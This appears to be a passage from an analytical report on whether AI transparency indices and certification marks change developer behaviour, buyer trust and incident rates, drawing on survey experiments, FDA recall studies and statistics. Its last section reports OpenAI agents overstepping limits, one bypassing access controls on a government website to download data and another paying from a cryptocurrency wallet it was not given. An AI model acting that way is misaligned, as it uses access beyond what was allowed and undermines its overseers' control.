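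For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers scored ten developers using public information they found themselves. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. For the second, in May 2024, they kept the same questions but asked companies to file reports, and 14 of the 19 they contacted did. The average rose to 58 and the highest to 85. All eight developers in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained one point and AI21 Labs gained 50.

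Some of the rise came from the new method, since a company knows its own documents better than an outsider searching online. But much of it came from new disclosures. On average, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those points, the average would have been about 44, still seven points above the 2023 figure. AI21 Labs, for example, published its first model card, a standard summary of a model's properties, for Jurassic-2. The American company Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 processors for 74 days.

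None of this required a company to build anything differently. The 2024 edition assessed AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI on the same models as before, so even the 50-point gain was for a model that already existed. Developers disclosed more where it was easy, and held back where they might be sued over copyright or privacy. The score for data labour, meaning the people who write and label training data, rose from 17% to 50% of the available points, largely because three developers stated that they used no outside labour. Among the other 11, the figure was 36%. The score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%.

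*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies developed internal processes to produce the information requested for the index's 2024 edition. Management-system certificates are meant to bring about this kind of change in how developers work. However, the report comes from the team that runs the index, and it gives no details of which companies built such processes or whether they kept them.

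Bommasani and colleagues also found that the six developers first scored in 2024 averaged only one point less than the eight that the index had scored before. In the face recognition case, by contrast, the companies named earlier did much better. A bad score in 2023 may therefore have mattered less than the request to file a report in 2024. The comparison is not conclusive, though, because the newcomers could also read the published questions beforehand, and all 14 developers had volunteered to report.

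### Why scores fell in 2025

The third edition, in December 2025, gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69, down about 17 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, presents the fall as a decline in transparency but notes that the criteria had changed. The published scores can be used to separate some of the causes.

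One cause was the choice of companies. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63 points. The four that joined it, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from about 55 to 49. These are their scores, with those from 2023 where they exist:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Author of the 2025 report |
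|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |

Holding the companies constant removes about eleven of the seventeen points. The remaining change is an average across nine companies. Seven of them fell, from an average of 54 to 39, while IBM and Writer rose sharply.

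The share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to the project web page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The researchers used public information to write reports for six companies that had not filed one, and those companies scored about half as high as the rest.

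Part of that gap exists because outsiders cannot find what a company has never published. But companies that do not file reports also seem to be less open in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that anyone can verify, such as whether the company has released a change log. Companies that filed reports met 4.6 of them on average, and the others met 3.5.

Among the seven companies that filed reports in both years, the median score fell from 56 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The average fell only from 56 to 54 because IBM gained 31 points.

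For 2025 the researchers also wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and left only nine unchanged. Many became harder to meet. In 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. To get credit for a reproducible evaluation, it now had to publish the code and prompts. A few indicators became easier to meet. A company could name its five largest sources of a type of data instead of all of them. If it did not know its energy use, it could earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that knew.

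The clearest test would compare the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues examined how the companies' answers to these had changed, but give no separate score for them. They give examples of information that companies published in 2024 and then withheld. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it used to train its model, and the energy use and carbon emissions of training. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta still named the type of processor it used but not how many, and released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral went further and changed its practice. Anyone could download its 2024 flagship model, but not its 2025 one.

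Stricter questions cannot explain these withdrawals, so at least part of the decline was real. Measuring how much would require scoring the 2025 reports by the 2024 rules, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### How much did the index itself achieve?

The six companies with three scores averaged about 36, then 54, then 43. The last average was still higher than the 2023 one after two years, even though the rules had become harder. But all of the gain came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had started lowest. The average of the other four fell, and Meta and OpenAI went from the top of the six to the bottom. Regression to the mean, as in King County after the outbreaks of 2015, probably explains some of the changes in rank.

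The evidence of an effect over a few weeks is firmer. In 2025, after the researchers sent out draft scores, companies corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Their scores then rose by an average of 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The models and questions stayed the same during this period, and little else could have prompted companies to revisit these answers. However, some of the gain came from correcting the researchers' mistakes, and a little came from making the scoring consistent.

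This kind of pressure can get companies to describe their security measures without getting them to adopt new ones. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration to take certain security measures, including protecting their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of the new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not give a rate of improvement. A company can also earn the index's point for security by describing measures it has had for years.

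Wan and colleagues regard the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, as evidence that the index improves companies' incentives. The best example is IBM, which followed the format of the researchers' sample answers in almost all of its disclosures, so the index plainly shaped how it reported. IBM was also the only company that described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and gave outside parties access to it. But all three companies sell mainly to businesses, and IBM advertises its models to them as trustworthy, so the companies had a commercial reason to be open with or without a score.

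The index scored five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI ranked fourth to seventh of the 13 companies, and Meta ranked ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking would encourage a company near the bottom to publish a few documents that are easy to produce, but would give a company in the middle no reason to do anything expensive.

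The December 2025 edition is the latest that Stanford CRFM lists. A separate study, *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026), scored 41 model releases on 24 of the index's requirements for disclosing how a developer carried out pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The releases met 8.9 of the 24 on average, and none met more than 18. Those that offered only downloadable weights averaged 5.2, while those that aimed to let others reproduce the model averaged 16.1. The researchers used an AI model for a first round of coding, then checked every score themselves. The kind of release a developer chooses seems to matter a great deal here, as it did in the index, where IBM and Meta both released downloadable models and finished 64 points apart.

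### When the law requires disclosure

A law binds even developers that would never apply for a mark or answer a questionnaire. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun, so nobody can measure their effects. But its rules for general-purpose models (roughly, foundation models) took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties starting a year later. They require every developer that offers such a model in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training data.

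Voluntary disclosure has failed most consistently on training data. In the 2025 index, companies earned 15% of the points for describing the properties of their data, and 8 of the 13 earned none. Wan and colleagues expect the law to raise these scores from 2026 onwards. They matched their questions to the EU's template for the training data summary, so a company that filled in the template would gain points almost automatically. Higher scores would therefore show that the law had made companies publish more, but not whether companies had also chosen their data with more care because others would see a summary.

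Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the general-purpose rules. In the 2025 index, signatories scored 11.2 points higher than other companies. The code appeared partway through Wan and colleagues' work on the index, and they do not think it influenced the scores. Companies that were already more open were apparently more willing to sign, which is another selection effect.

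Wan and colleagues do see one sign that the code has influenced practice. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should address, and Google included that risk in the next version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe dangers from its models. The match is close, and the framework is more relevant than another published document because it governs decisions about real models. But this is a single example, and Google could have had other reasons. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the code. Stronger evidence would be a model that Google tested differently, changed or held back because of the new entry.

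## Do buyers reward certified AI systems?

In most experiments, people say they would trust an AI system more, and be more willing to use it, if it carried a certification label. But two studies found little or no effect on trust, and none of the experiments recorded an actual purchase. There is even less evidence about companies and public authorities, although they are the buyers most likely to ask a supplier for a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001.

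### Experiments in which labels raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested a real mark, the Swiss Digital Trust Label. They surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. After reading about the label, participants rated the same two systems again as if both had earned it.

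With a label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses, and willingness to use rose from 53 to 61. For low-stakes uses, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. People still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one. The published effect sizes, between 0.27 and 0.51, are the average change divided by how much the changes varied from person to person. Experiments with separate groups usually divide by how much people's ratings vary, and on that scale the gains are only about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

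Participants who rate a system, read about a label and then rate the system again can easily guess what the researchers expect. The study had no comparison group that rated the system twice without seeing the label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owns the label, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, though the researchers state that they alone designed and analysed the study.

It is also unclear whether people trusted the labelled systems for the right reasons. Only 55% of those surveyed thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom pointed out that the label gave no information about accuracy and could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 had expected the criterion "fair user interaction" to mean what it did.

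de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, compared separate groups, so most participants had no earlier rating to revise. In the first of their three experiments, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides who gets an interview. Half of them saw a certification label. On seven-point scales, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points, trust in its goodwill and integrity by 0.84, and the intention to use it by 1.10.

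The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. Compared with no label, the simple label raised the intention to use MyJob by 2.21 points and the detailed one by 2.46. The detailed label also produced more trust than the simple one. The simple label's effect on intentions was twice as large as in the first experiment, even though the imaginary system was the same. The researchers also recruited both groups through social media and direct messages, so the exact size of either effect deserves little weight.

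The third experiment is the most reliable. Its 846 participants came from the online platform Prolific and roughly matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. The average intention to use the system was 3.40 without a label and 4.04 with one, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Since 4 is the midpoint of the scale, the label raised the average from mild reluctance to neutrality. The effect was about the same for high-stakes and low-stakes systems, whereas Scharowski and colleagues found a larger one for high-stakes systems.

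For several of these systems, the person giving the rating would not be the buyer. For example, an employer chooses the software that screens job applications, and applicants can usually only accept it or not apply. The applicants' trust affects the developer's sales only if employers fear losing applicants or attracting complaints.

### Experiments in which labels made little difference

In an online experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (*In seal we trust?*, 2024) found that seals generally did not increase trust in AI systems, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals to verify the AI system itself, although verification seals were the kind they understood least.

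Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, studied how much money people would give a financial adviser as well as how much they trusted it. Their 520 participants, recruited in Germany, imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. One group was offered an AI system with no quality assurance, and another was offered a certified human adviser. A third group was offered an AI system certified by TÜV AI.Lab, part of a German inspection organisation best known for testing cars. The fourth was offered an AI system with a mathematical proof that it followed the client's risk preferences.

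Neither the certificate nor the proof made a significant difference to trust or to the sum invested:

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

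The paper's full title asks whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior". The main evidence that it is decisive is the higher median for the verified adviser, but a rank-based test showed no significant difference among the three AI advisers. A modest effect is still possible. The sums varied so widely that the certificate could plausibly have lowered the average investment by about €5,000 or raised it by about €10,000.

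The way certification was described to participants may have affected the results. Tausch and colleagues told the certified group that an outside body had tested the adviser, but added that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not ensure that a system functions correctly either. Participants in the third *Beyond Black Boxes* experiment read that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, but were given no such warning. If the warning accounts for the different results, labels may be most persuasive to people who do not know the labels' limits.

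The adviser's results had a much clearer effect than the certificate. At the end, participants learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years, and trust differed substantially between the two groups. A mark may therefore matter most before customers have any experience of a product. Fischer and colleagues interviewed people who work with AI about AI labels and likewise found that trust came mainly from personal experience and responsible authorities.

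### The trust tipping point

One proposed explanation for the conflicting results is that labels help only when people do not yet trust a product much. Martin Adam, Sebastian Lins and colleagues developed this idea for websites, and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology summarises their work in an announcement, *Neuer Artikel “The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications”* (2023). The researchers ran an online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. Certificates made a website seem more trustworthy if its initial trustworthiness was below a certain level, which they call the trust tipping point. Above that level, certificates had no significant effect on trust and did not make visitors more likely to register.

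People may learn a lot from a seal on an unfamiliar website, but they learn little from one on a well-known website they already believe is safe. According to Tausch and colleagues, Wischnewski's team used this reasoning to explain why AI seals had no general effect in their 2024 experiment. It also fits the Swiss survey, where the label helped more in high-stakes uses, which people had initially trusted less.

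It does not explain the AI experiments as a group, though. The table below converts their trust ratings to a common scale from 0 to 100:

| Experiment | Trust without a label | Trust with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high-stakes uses | 49 | 58 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low-stakes uses | 67 | 73 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment (trust in competence) | 55 | 68 |
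| Tausch and colleagues, certified AI adviser | 54 | 52 |

A single tipping point for all AI systems would have to be above 67, because the label still raised trust in the low-stakes Swiss systems. A certificate should then have raised trust in the AI investment adviser, which started at 54, but it did not. The researchers asked about trust in different ways, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, and the tipping point may differ between products. But if researchers can choose a different tipping point for each product after seeing the results, the theory can explain any outcome. To test it properly, researchers would first measure people's trust in several AI systems, predict which would benefit from a label, and then add labels at random.

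The experiments presented the label differently, which is at least as likely an explanation. The Swiss survey and *Beyond Black Boxes* gave participants a short description of a system and drew their attention to the label. In the investment experiment, participants also went through a simulated advice interview and saw a portfolio, so the certificate was one detail among many. Real buyers usually have plenty of other information too, such as price and brand.

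### Who awards the mark

People care who certifies AI systems. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation (NGO) and 5% a company. Interviewees stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the organisations they assess, a condition that certification bodies paid by their applicants do not meet.

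Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, compared how much 404 people in the UK would approve of different types of AI certifier. Each participant rated one type, on a scale of 1 to 7, for eight uses of AI, such as allocating social housing, analysing medical images and setting insurance prices. All of them read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards. The government received an average rating of 4.79, NGOs 4.47, commercial certifiers 4.19 and companies that certified themselves 4.17.

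The preference for government certifiers was significant over commercial certifiers and self-declaration, but not over NGOs. When Blösser and Weihrauch analysed each field separately, they found this preference only in health and safety, not in finance or social services. They chose the UK as a hard test because it had the lowest trust in government in Europe, so people elsewhere may favour government certifiers more strongly. Still, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings is only about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

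The near tie between commercial certifiers and self-declaration is more troubling for voluntary marks. An outside audit costs money, and a developer can recover that cost only if buyers value the audit more than the developer's own word. The participants did not, perhaps because they did not understand the difference. They were members of the public, and a purchasing department may understand it better. But the result suggests that a developer selling to consumers would gain little extra approval by paying a private certification body, even if the audit were rigorous.

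### What happens to systems without a mark

A mark can also help its holder by making competitors look worse. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues had every participant rate two AI systems. For one group, only the first system had a label, and for the other, neither did. The average intention to use the second system was 3.03 when the first had a label and 3.32 when it did not. Trust in the second system's competence was also lower when the first had a label (3.92 compared with 4.21), but trust in its goodwill and integrity did not differ significantly.

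Among participants who saw both labelled and unlabelled systems, the gap in intentions between the two was 1.01 points. The higher rating for the labelled system accounted for 0.64 points, the lower rating for the unlabelled one for 0.29, and a difference that existed even without labels for 0.08. A developer might therefore gain more from a certificate when customers compare its product directly with an uncertified one. It might also want a certificate to avoid losing customers to certified competitors. This would increase demand for certificates, but each developer's advantage would shrink as more competitors became certified.

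The experiment probably overstates the harm to uncertified products, because participants read that the second system "has not received a certification label", which sellers do not normally advertise. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 participants in Germany and Austria rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness, and others had no label and no comment on its absence. Trust, acceptance and the intention to use a product all rose with its grade. Products without a label received about the same ratings as those with the middle grade.

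Like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, these participants seem to have treated an unknown product as an average one. In a voluntary scheme with grades, a developer expecting a high grade would therefore gain from displaying it, one expecting a middle grade would gain almost nothing, and one expecting a low grade would do better without a label. Buyers might eventually learn that unlabelled products tend to be worse, but Pfeuffer's participants showed no sign of suspecting this. A mandatory label would stop developers from hiding low grades.

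Pfeuffer also found that advertising slogans did not affect ratings, with or without a label. The grades did not change what people thought of the brand either. If that also holds for real companies, a developer could not expect a label on one product to improve its general reputation. However, the brands were invented and participants saw each product only briefly, so the experiment is weak evidence about companies that display a mark for years.

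### From ratings to purchases

Participants in these experiments stated their intentions but did not have to act on them. de Almeida and colleagues measured agreement with statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future", but participants who agreed did not have to give the system a real CV. The investment experiment asked participants how much they would invest from an imaginary inheritance, so they risked no real money.

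Pfeuffer came closer to measuring a price by showing participants two grades and asking how much more they would pay for a product with the higher one. They offered more when the difference between the grades was larger. Pfeuffer's *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* describes an earlier experiment with 102 people that gave a similar result for data security and privacy labels. But asking people how much more they would pay suggests to them that the better grade should cost more. In a shop, customers would also have to weigh the grade against the product's features and other things they could buy.

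People who trust a product more tend to commit more to it, but in the investment experiment, trust explained less than a quarter of the variation in the sums people chose (a correlation of 0.46). If a label raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, about as much as the Swiss label did for high-stakes uses, the average investment would rise by about €4,300, or 8%, assuming the whole correlation reflected an effect of trust on investment. The true increase would probably be smaller, since people who like taking financial risks may both trust the adviser more and invest more.

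Warning labels can also change people's opinion of an AI system more than they change its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels telling users that an AI system was sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter them. The experiment compared three warnings of increasing severity with no label among 2,610 people. The two stronger warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the system and their stated likelihood of returning to it, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

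Of the experiments described here, only the field experiment on websites measured a real commercial decision, which was whether visitors registered. Certificates made no difference to registrations on websites that people already found trustworthy enough. If AI products follow the same pattern, an unknown developer would gain more from a mark than a famous developer would. That would be a problem for certification schemes, which often rely on well-known holders to make the mark recognisable.

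### Companies, public bodies and investors

Organisations can reward a mark more strongly than consumers do, by refusing to buy products without it. Some buyers require the British cybersecurity certificate Cyber Essentials, and some require SOC 2. Such a requirement can make a certificate valuable even if nobody in the buying organisation trusts the product more because of it.

Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of winning a contract that would bring it €1 million in profit. If the buyer gives certified bidders extra points, and these raise the developer's chance to 35%, the certificate is worth €50,000. If the buyer excludes uncertified bidders, the certificate is worth €300,000, because the developer can't win without it. Three contracts with that exclusion would make it worth €900,000. In the earlier example of a developer facing a lax audit, the certificate had to be worth more than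 €800,000 before a €200,000 improvement paid off.

A buyer that requires a certificate gives developers a reason to look for the cheapest one it accepts. To reward better systems rather than just certified ones, the buyer would have to specify the standard, the certification bodies it accepts and the products the certificate must cover. It could also ask for the audit findings to tell a narrow pass from a strong result.

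No published study seems to have counted the contracts that developers won because of an AI mark, or the suppliers that buyers replaced for lack of one. Early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001 told BSI in interviews that they hoped for an advantage over competitors, but this isn't evidence that they made more sales. Wiesche and Krcmar ran an experiment with 43 professionals who make decisions about cloud services, varying the certifier's reputation and the quality of its audit. They measured how well the service seemed to protect privacy, but not which supplier won a contract.

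Public tenders could provide better evidence, since many authorities publish their requirements and the winning bidder. A researcher could compare who bids and who wins before and after an authority starts asking for a certificate, using similar authorities that do not ask for one as a control group. This comparison would show whether the certificate had commercial value. Finding out whether suppliers improved their systems to get it would also require testing those systems before and after certification.

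Investors could also reward a mark by favouring certified companies or offering them better terms. The 2026 survey of venture-capital practitioners cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggests that investors would find a trustworthy certificate useful, since most respondents valued responsible AI but few felt able to assess the risks. However, the survey covers investors' beliefs about AI companies and does not show how they respond when a certified company seeks funding. An investor who doubts a company's safety practices can also hire a technical expert to examine the company privately, and may learn more from that than from a mark.

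## Do certified AI systems cause fewer incidents?

Nobody knows whether certified AI systems cause fewer incidents than uncertified ones. No published study seems to have compared the two, and no public source holds all the records such a study would need. The closest evidence is about recalls of AI medical devices in the United States.

### What an incident rate needs

To compare incident rates, a researcher needs a count of incidents, a count of systems in use and a record of which systems were certified at the time. Suppose a database lists 12 incidents in a year among 200 certified systems and 60 among 2,000 uncertified ones. The certified systems had fewer incidents but a higher rate, 6% compared with 3%, so comparing the counts alone would be misleading.

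Studies should also classify each incident by whether the system was certified when it happened. If a system causes harm in March and receives its certificate in July, the incident belongs to the uncertified group. If a certification body revokes a certificate because of a serious incident, a researcher working from today's list of holders would count that incident against the uncertified systems, making the certified ones look safer than they were.

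The number of systems in use is usually the hardest figure to find. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be using them more, or detection and reporting may have improved. Self-driving cars are an exception, because US regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Almost every large American employer uses software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences. A hospital could divide harms by the number of AI outputs, decisions clinicians make with AI, or patient visits in which AI plays any part, and Santoro notes that each would give a different rate for the same harms.

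### What the public records contain

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of news reports about harm involving AI. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the more than 750 incidents it held by 2024. Time reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October, but attributes part of the growth to the media. The number of entries also differs from the number of events. When entries began to multiply in 2022, the editors planned to treat an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a "variant" of a known incident.

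The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the events involving AI into incidents, which caused actual harm, hazards, which could plausibly have caused harm, and unrelated news. The OECD gives two different figures, 10 and 30, for the number of incidents and hazards identified each day from about 1,000 events. The monitor records details including the country, the type of harm and its severity. The OECD acknowledges that it probably captures only a subset of incidents worldwide.

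Neither source counts the systems in use or records whether a system was certified. An OECD presentation reports an "incidence rate" that has stayed stable while the number of incidents has grown, but this rate divides incidents by all AI-related events in the news. If journalists wrote about twice as many product launches, the rate would fall even if no system became safer.

Certificate registers have different gaps. The main international one, IAF CertSearch, belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditors. By January 2025, it held over 2.5 million certificates for all kinds of standards (Johnston, 2025, *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*). However, according to a guide from IAF CertSearch (2019), users can only check a company or certificate they already know of, and cannot generate lists because these could harm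 certification bodies or their customers. A researcher could look up each company named in an incident report, but could not count the certified companies that had no incidents.

A company's absence from the register also proves little. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditor, holds that a certification body may not pass on certificate data without the customer's written consent (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). The British accreditor UKAS has an open register of the organisations it accredits. The consultancy Tesseract Academy searched it for ISO/IEC 42001 nine months after BSI announced its accreditation for that standard and found no entries (*The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls*, 2026).

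Even with a complete register, researchers would still have to match incidents to certificates. A journalist may report that a company's chatbot gave dangerous advice, while the company's certificate covers how it manages only some of its products. The researcher would have to read the scope of each certificate to decide whether the chatbot counts as certified. An insurer is better placed because it knows how many clients it has, which are certified and which make claims. Claims data on firms with cybersecurity certificates are one example.

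### How many systems would a study need?

Serious incidents are rare, so a study needs many systems to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose 2% of uncertified systems have a serious incident each year and certification cuts this to 1%. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. They also commonly test at the 5% level, which means that if there were no difference, the study would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The number of systems needed in each group is approximately:

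*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two incident rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% level and 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the calculation is:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The study would therefore need about 4,600 systems in all, with 46 incidents expected in the uncertified group and 23 in the certified one. With only 100 systems in each group, the expected numbers would be two and one. The certified group would then have at least as many incidents as the uncertified group about 39% of the time, even though certification had halved the risk.

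Even with an unlimited number of uncertified systems to compare against, a researcher would need nearly 800 certified ones, by the same formula. Know Center had announced one certified system when it launched its Austrian seal.

A longer study would need fewer systems. Over two years the incident rates would be roughly 4% and 2%, so about 1,140 systems in each group would be enough, although developers might change many of them in that time. A study of more common faults could be smaller still. If certification reduced the share of systems with some minor fault from 20% to 10%, about 200 systems in each group would be enough, but fewer minor faults might not mean fewer serious incidents.

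These figures assume that systems fail independently. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's processes, and one bad process can cause faults in all the company's products. Fifty products from one company therefore give much less information than 50 products from 50 companies. A large sample also would not remove the selection effect.

### When better reporting looks like worse safety

Certification may change how many incidents become known as well as how many happen. A company that takes the monitoring duties in ISO/IEC 42001 seriously should notice more of its own failures, and it may be more willing to report them.

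Suppose there are 2,300 certified systems and 2,300 uncertified ones, and the certified systems cause 23 incidents while the uncertified ones cause 46. If 90% of the incidents involving certified systems become known but only 30% of the others do, the public record will include about 21 incidents for certified systems and 14 for uncertified ones. Certified systems will then appear to cause 50% more incidents, even though they cause half as many. In this example, certified systems look worse whenever their incidents are more than twice as likely to become known than those of uncertified systems.

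The bias can also go in the other direction, because a developer that could lose its certificate after an incident has a reason to keep quiet about it. To avoid both problems, researchers need to study incidents that are hard to hide, such as car crashes, or use outside testers who look equally hard for faults in certified and uncertified systems.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices are better documented than most AI products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised and keeps a database of recalls. In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched the two for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025).

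Of 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) had at least one recall. Together they had 182 recalls, because Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. But about 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year after clearance, and about 92% had none in the first five.

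Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's summary of each device reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a trial that followed new patients. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This figure is adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020.

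One explanation is that clinical testing catches faults before a device goes on sale. Another is that manufacturers that test thoroughly also design more carefully. The number of units in use could also matter, but the model did not include it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. These companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to discover a fault.

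A later study of 903 devices makes the link with validation look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. They then used a statistical model to account for other characteristics, including whether a device combined software with hardware. Devices combining the two had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

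For a typical radiology device that combined the two and had no safety problems on record, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study (95% interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). Because these intervals largely overlap, validation may still prevent recalls, but the data cannot show how many. Both studies drew on the FDA's list and cover largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

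FDA authorisation is a legal condition for selling these devices, not an ethics mark. Most AI devices obtain it by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains. All the devices in both studies had authorisation, so neither study could compare authorised devices with unauthorised ones. The results give some support to making evidence from real patients or users a criterion for a mark, but they don't show whether a voluntary certificate would reduce recalls.

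The sample was also small for this purpose. If half of the 950 devices had carried an ethics mark that cut the yearly recall rate from 2% to 1%, a one-year study would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. A manufacturer has to discover a fault before it can recall a device, and Lee and colleagues counted software updates only if the manufacturer had labelled them as recalls.

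### OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and by 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. In one, an internal model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it.

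It is unclear how many of the cases happened while OpenAI held the certificate, so they don't establish that it failed. The earliest case dates from January 2026, most are from May or June, and the latest is from 6 October. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page mentions the certificate but doesn't give its date or the certification body. Two third-party tracking sites give a rough idea of the date. Efros found no such certificate as of May 2026, whereas StackPosture found it listed on OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June. If both are right, the January case came before the certificate was public, and the cryptocurrency payment, on 26 June, came after.

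The scope is also hard to determine. OpenAI says it covers the AI that the company makes and supplies for both consumers and businesses. This broad description does not specify whether an unreleased model in an internal test is included. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated on 28 July, shows which products fall under several other standards but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

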